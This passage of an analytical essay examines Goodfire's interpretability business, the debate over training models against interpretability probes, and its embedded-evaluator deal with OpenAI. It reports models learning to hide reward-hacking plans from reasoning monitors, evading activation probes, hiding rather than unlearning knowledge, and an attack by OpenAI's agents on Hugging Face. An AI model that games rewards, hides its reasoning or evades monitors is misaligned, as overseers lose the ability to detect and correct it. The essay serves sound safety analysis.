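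The training may fail to remove the lying and, worse, the developer may lose the means of detecting it. This threatens a hope McGrath traces to Amodei's essay, that developers would keep interpretability out of training and use it as a test set, much as teachers keep exam questions from students. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train on the activations too, they have nothing obvious left to check.

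OpenAI's work on "obfuscated reward hacking" is some evidence for the worry. When researchers punished a model for showing a plan to cheat in its written reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down the plan. Other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade detectors that read activations. One critic in the LessWrong thread *themanxloiner's shortform* argued that the guess-and-check McGrath complains about is "one of the biggest assurances we have" that nobody is optimising a model's internals to look good.

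### McGrath's replies

McGrath accepts that naive versions fail in this way. His first reply is the hallucination experiment, in which the probes read a frozen copy of the model. He reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and he was surprised that the probe still worked on the trained model.

This is evidence against the claim that any such training must ruin the probe. But the frozen copy only stops a model from disguising its own activations. The model could still learn to write false statements that the probe doesn't flag when it reads the copy's activations. Hallucination is also a favourable case, because a model can often satisfy the probe by checking a claim or withdrawing it. If deception itself earns reward, a model may learn to hide it more easily than it learns to stop.

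Defenders of this research similarly argue that gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to improve the score, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the behaviour is to change. They worry more that developers will keep retraining the probe as the model changes, which could teach the model to be unreadable by any kind of probe. In reinforcement learning, they think a probe will be harder to evade when the gradient doesn't pass through it. One critic disagrees and expects evasion learned this way to work against other probes too, which researchers could test directly.

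McGrath's second reply is to use one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run on every example, and SAEs would suit. Tests happen once before release, so developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length or "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath calls every such solution hypothetical for now. He also warns that tools that rely on the same assumption, such as superposition, may share blind spots. Cammarata's work could help, because a test based on neurons would not depend on that assumption.

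*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some support to both sides. The researchers examined "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of those they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which is the sort of failure critics predict. But they used neurons to help show how the hiding worked, so a tool that had played no part in the training could still help reveal it. This is only indirect evidence about McGrath's split, because not all of the methods trained against an interpretability tool.

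His third reply, on LessWrong, was that he would endorse these techniques in a risky setting such as a frontier training run only given "a strong solution to the train/test issue". The critic who had raised the alarm called this a substantial update and favoured more research on how large the effect is.

The condition leaves room for judgement. McGrath said that Goodfire might sell "intermediate techniques" that improve alignment and add a small, bounded amount of capability, such as ways to reduce hallucinations or control what a model learns from preference data. He didn't say what would count as a strong solution, or who would decide. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire make this a practical question.

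### Should researchers study it at all?

One answer to Benson, which grew into a separate LessWrong post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, appeals to human compassion. People feel for a friend whom they merely believe to be suffering, even far away, so something in the brain must attach reward to an internal belief. Compassion doesn't wear off as people learn to fool it. This suggests that rewarding internal states can work in some minds, though it doesn't show how to do it in a language model.

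Other defenders point out that all training rewards a proxy for what developers want. They see no reason in principle to accept rewarding behaviour but forbid rewarding internals. Internals may also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. And they doubt that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test critics want to protect.

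These are good reasons to run experiments on small models, but weaker reasons to use the technique on a frontier model, because a developer who stops seeing misbehaviour will be tempted to assume it is gone. The critics' main question is whether a different tool can reliably find the dishonesty that remains after training with one tool has made a model look honest. That question is still open. Goodfire's result with hallucinations doesn't answer it, because the tool that still worked after training was the one used in training. A better test would plant a known deceptive habit in a model, train against it with one tool, and give the model to investigators who have other tools and don't know whether the training worked.

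## Who pays, and whether the incentives fit safety

McGrath says he would not yet use intentional design on a frontier training run. But Goodfire's investors expect a large return, and frontier labs spend more on training than anyone else. He will find that position much easier to hold if the company can make its money elsewhere.

### The money and the mission

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. In the 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam said the mission was to significantly reduce the risks of AI through interpretability research. Directors can turn down a profitable contract for the sake of the mission, but the legal form doesn't specify when they should, and outsiders have little power to make them.

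At that point Goodfire had raised $7 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. In February 2026 it announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic is also a backer, according to The Information, so at least one frontier lab has a financial interest in how Goodfire does.

Labenz asked in 2024 whether customers would pay for a seat on a software tool or for a costly analysis of a single question. Balsam didn't choose between the two, but said he expected dozens of interpretability companies to appear, with tools for regulators, auditors, businesses that use AI and frontier labs designing models. He wanted Goodfire to be "foundational to all of it". So the founders had frontier labs in mind as users from the beginning, although Balsam was describing a whole industry rather than a sales plan.

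By the time Balsam and McGrath returned to The Cognitive Revolution, shortly after the 2026 funding round, Goodfire's business was more clearly defined. It worked with large enterprises and organisations in life sciences, financial services and government that had their own models or wanted to adapt an open one. Its Alzheimer's research with Prima Mente is an example from the life sciences. Contracts started at seven figures. Balsam said that Goodfire still relied mostly on traditional training when it adapted a model for a customer. He hoped customers would eventually write a specification and get back a model that followed it. Investors were funding intentional design before most customers were buying it.

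Goodfire would have to sell a lot of this work to justify its valuation. To bring in $100 million a year, it would need more than 8,300 Silico users at $1,000 per user per month, or 50 projects a year at $2 million each, and each project would need its own researchers.

### What Goodfire publishes and what it keeps back

Balsam said on the 2026 podcast that Goodfire wanted to develop its methods in public as much as it could. He pointed to the hallucination paper, which he called "a bit of a recipe" for others to follow. Goodfire also had unreleased results from other intentional design techniques, and planned to share more as it became confident in them.

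McGrath gave two reasons for holding back. He gave the commercial one first because he expected an "enormous eye roll" from some listeners if he talked only about safety. The other was that people exploring a potentially dangerous technique should leave themselves a line of retreat. If they publish every step except the last and then discover that the last one is harmful, it is too late to stop anyone else from taking it. He said the company was being more "cagey" than he found comfortable as a scientist.

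Neither reason justifies keeping quiet about failures. Labenz made this point by citing OpenAI's paper on obfuscated reward hacking, which was valuable because it warned other developers about a mistake they might have made. Goodfire has published some of its own failures, including its mostly unsuccessful attempts to repair the faults it found in models trained on Dolci. It would be harder for the company to publish a result that made one of its products look unsafe.

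Labenz also asked how anyone could sell a technique worth tens of millions of dollars that took only three sentences to explain, and wondered about patents. Balsam answered by describing the project work, in which Goodfire's staff apply the techniques for the customer. This lets Goodfire charge for a technique without revealing it, but also gives the company a reason to keep its best methods secret.

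Balsam thinks the business itself also gives Goodfire a reason to be cautious. Goodfire sells guardrails that monitor models in use, and he said that if it destroyed monitorability it would destroy one of its own products. This incentive is real, but it would take effect slowly, because a model that has learned to evade a monitor sets off fewer alarms, which looks like success to the customer. Goodfire would lose business only after something visibly went wrong or someone with different tools found the problem.

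McGrath's rule was "first, do no harm". Anthropic plans to use interpretability as a final test of its models, and he didn't want to disrupt that. Before using these techniques on a frontier model, he would want reasonably serious auditing games, like the DeepMind team's hidden-goal exercise, to show that auditors could find problems at least as well as before. Balsam said he wouldn't recommend using the techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that there might be purposes for which nobody should ever use them. He also said that if Goodfire solved alignment, it would not keep the solution to itself for profit. These commitments are sensible, but Goodfire itself decides whether it has met them.

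### "Terrible customers"

The February funding round set off an argument on LessWrong, where a user asked whether $150 million was a big deal for the field. The main critic thought it was a mildly big deal, because there was now a lab whose whole business was to measure misalignment with interpretability and then train against the measurement, which the critic expected to make interpretability harder overall. McGrath replied with his condition about frontier training runs. He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence, and said he was surprised to have to make that promise.

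The critic welcomed the promise but asked how it fitted with selling to the leading AI companies. They had all said they aimed to build exactly that within two or three years, and the critic thought they were likely to be Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought that highly unlikely, calling them "terrible customers" from a purely commercial point of view. They are so few, he said, that any one of them would want exclusivity, and Goodfire would accept that only for an enormous sum. A lab asked to pay that much would have a strong incentive to build the tools itself, which is close to what its staff already do. He also expected the best techniques to need major changes to a lab's training system, and Goodfire could hardly help make those changes without revealing how the techniques worked.

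The critic agreed about the secrecy but doubted that the changes would be major, because a lab could simply use a probe's output as a reward in post-training, much as Goodfire had done with hallucinations. In another LessWrong discussion, one interpretability researcher expected any use of internals to be a "massive pain" in the labs' highly optimised systems, while a commenter estimated that it would take a few days to set up. If the commenter is right, technical difficulty won't keep these methods out of frontier training. It won't protect Goodfire's sales either, since a lab that can add a probe in a few days has little need to pay for one.

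McGrath raised the question of why Goodfire didn't rule out the leading labs as customers. He answered that it might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly benign, or techniques that helped alignment and added only a little capability. If Goodfire developed a training method that passed all his tests, he would want the labs to have it, because such a method is "worthless unless actually deployed when it counts". He admitted that he hadn't yet worked out how that would happen. The main tension in his position is that his mission depends on frontier labs adopting the tools, while his commercial argument explains why they probably won't buy them.

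The critic then asked where investors thought the profits would come from, if not from frontier training. McGrath confirmed another commenter's impression that training on interpretability was only one of several directions at Goodfire and not crucial to its profitability. Someone replied to dispute this, citing the company's marketing and conversations with people who had worked with it. McGrath did not identify another source of profit in his comment. The more plausible candidates are scientific discoveries and customers who train their own specialised models, which is roughly the business Balsam described on the podcast.

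The critic thought Goodfire would most likely work with a frontier lab for a while and then sell itself to that lab. The critic noted that building a machine learning company to sell to a frontier lab had worked well for others. McGrath's objections to the labs as customers mostly disappear if a lab buys Goodfire, because the lab then gets exclusivity automatically, has no supplier to cut out, and can see every technique it has paid for.

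Finally, the critic said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and that some of these agreements were secret. The critic thought this, together with the new commercial focus, made it hard to trust Goodfire to respond to evidence that its methods were dangerous, and so wanted someone else to do that research. McGrath called the concern fair. He said Goodfire no longer had non-disparagement clauses in its default paperwork, but he didn't think it appropriate to go into details. He accepted that this was a barrier to trust and hoped the company would earn it through its future actions.

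His answer deals with new employees better than with earlier ones. He doesn't say whether Goodfire released people who had already signed, and they are best placed to say whether the company had ignored a warning.

### OpenAI tries to buy the company

Within months, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed either an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

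The talks ended without a sale. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. "More valuable" might mean more useful to the world or worth more money, and Mowshowitz tells readers to draw their own conclusions about the motive. Refusing $5 billion would be strong evidence of commitment to the mission if the founders didn't expect another such offer, but much weaker evidence if they expected a better one.

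On 16 November OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to place researchers inside the company. The others were METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. In September, after details emerged of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

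Goodfire's assignment differs from the others. OpenAI, in a description Mowshowitz quotes, says Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyse what happens inside models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the collaboration progresses.

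### Who pays and who may publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the lab nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, which will provide only computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's description of Goodfire's role doesn't mention a fee in either direction, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire. That matters because a company that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to soften bad news.

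Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can tell the public what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people senior to the researchers under review will see the material withheld from the public.

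A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

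These terms are restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even so, Apollo and Transluce have published enough about their terms for readers to judge what it might mean when they don't comment on something.

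In its description of Goodfire's work, OpenAI promises publication but doesn't say what happens if the two companies disagree about publishing. It does list conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and publication rules among its protocols for the programme. Goodfire's conflicts are unusual because OpenAI recently explored buying the company, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in it.

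### Contract work or a way in

Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. His description fits the assignment well, whoever is paying, because Goodfire's main job is to tell OpenAI's researchers what is going wrong so that they can fix it, whereas an independent assessor tells outsiders whether a company's safety claims are true.

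There is a good case that interpretability can make a difference through this arrangement. OpenAI keeps its training data private, so work like Goodfire's on Dolci has to happen inside the company. Only OpenAI's researchers can change a training run while it is under way. A warning during the run could help them prevent a fault, whereas a critical public report months later can embarrass OpenAI into doing better next time. If McGrath is right that a safety technique is worthless unless someone uses it when it can make a difference, some version of this arrangement was necessary.

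It also lets McGrath test his work on real problems, which he founded the company to do. His tools have less published evidence behind them in frontier training than in any other setting, and OpenAI's researchers will soon notice if the findings are useless.

The danger is that people will also treat the work as an independent check. Suppose OpenAI changes its data each time Goodfire finds a fault, until Goodfire finds no more. OpenAI will then have selected, slowly and by hand, for a model in which Goodfire's tools detect no faults. The pressure is far weaker than if a probe supplied rewards during training, but Goodfire would no longer be the right company to certify the result. Other assessors in the programme could do that. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. But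 the work OpenAI describes for the other three relies mainly on tests, transcripts and written reasoning, so a second team with different interpretability tools would be a better check on Goodfire's tools.

### February's expectations in November

McGrath was right that a deal with a frontier lab would have to be enormous, but he was wrong, or at least too confident, about how distant such labs were from his business. He had expected a lab to cut out a costly supplier. Nine months after he called frontier labs terrible customers, OpenAI had considered paying billions for Goodfire and then brought in Goodfire's researchers.

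His worry about revealing techniques may explain why Goodfire's own researchers will use its platform on OpenAI's models. This lets them share findings without handing over the platform. It may not protect the company for long, because OpenAI's researchers could work out the methods by watching them in use.

The critic correctly expected a partnership with a frontier lab, but thought an acquisition would come afterwards. Instead, the acquisition talks came first and failed. An acquisition could still happen, since a successful partnership would give OpenAI better grounds for another offer. The critic's question about profits is also still open. A $5 billion price shows that a buyer might reward Goodfire's investors, but it doesn't show that the company can earn a profit by selling its tools.

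Goodfire has stayed within the exceptions McGrath set out in February, though it has stretched one of them. He called monitoring models in use almost certainly benign, but at OpenAI, Goodfire will monitor and debug training itself, where a repair can make a model more capable as well as safer. OpenAI's description doesn't mention using the readings as rewards, so the arrangement as announced stays within the limit McGrath set for frontier training runs.

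McGrath's promise about self-improving superintelligence is harder to apply. It covers Goodfire's own work, but the critic had asked about its customers' work. McGrath first answered that the leading labs probably wouldn't be customers. Now that Goodfire is helping to debug OpenAI's training runs, he needs an answer that doesn't depend on that prediction.
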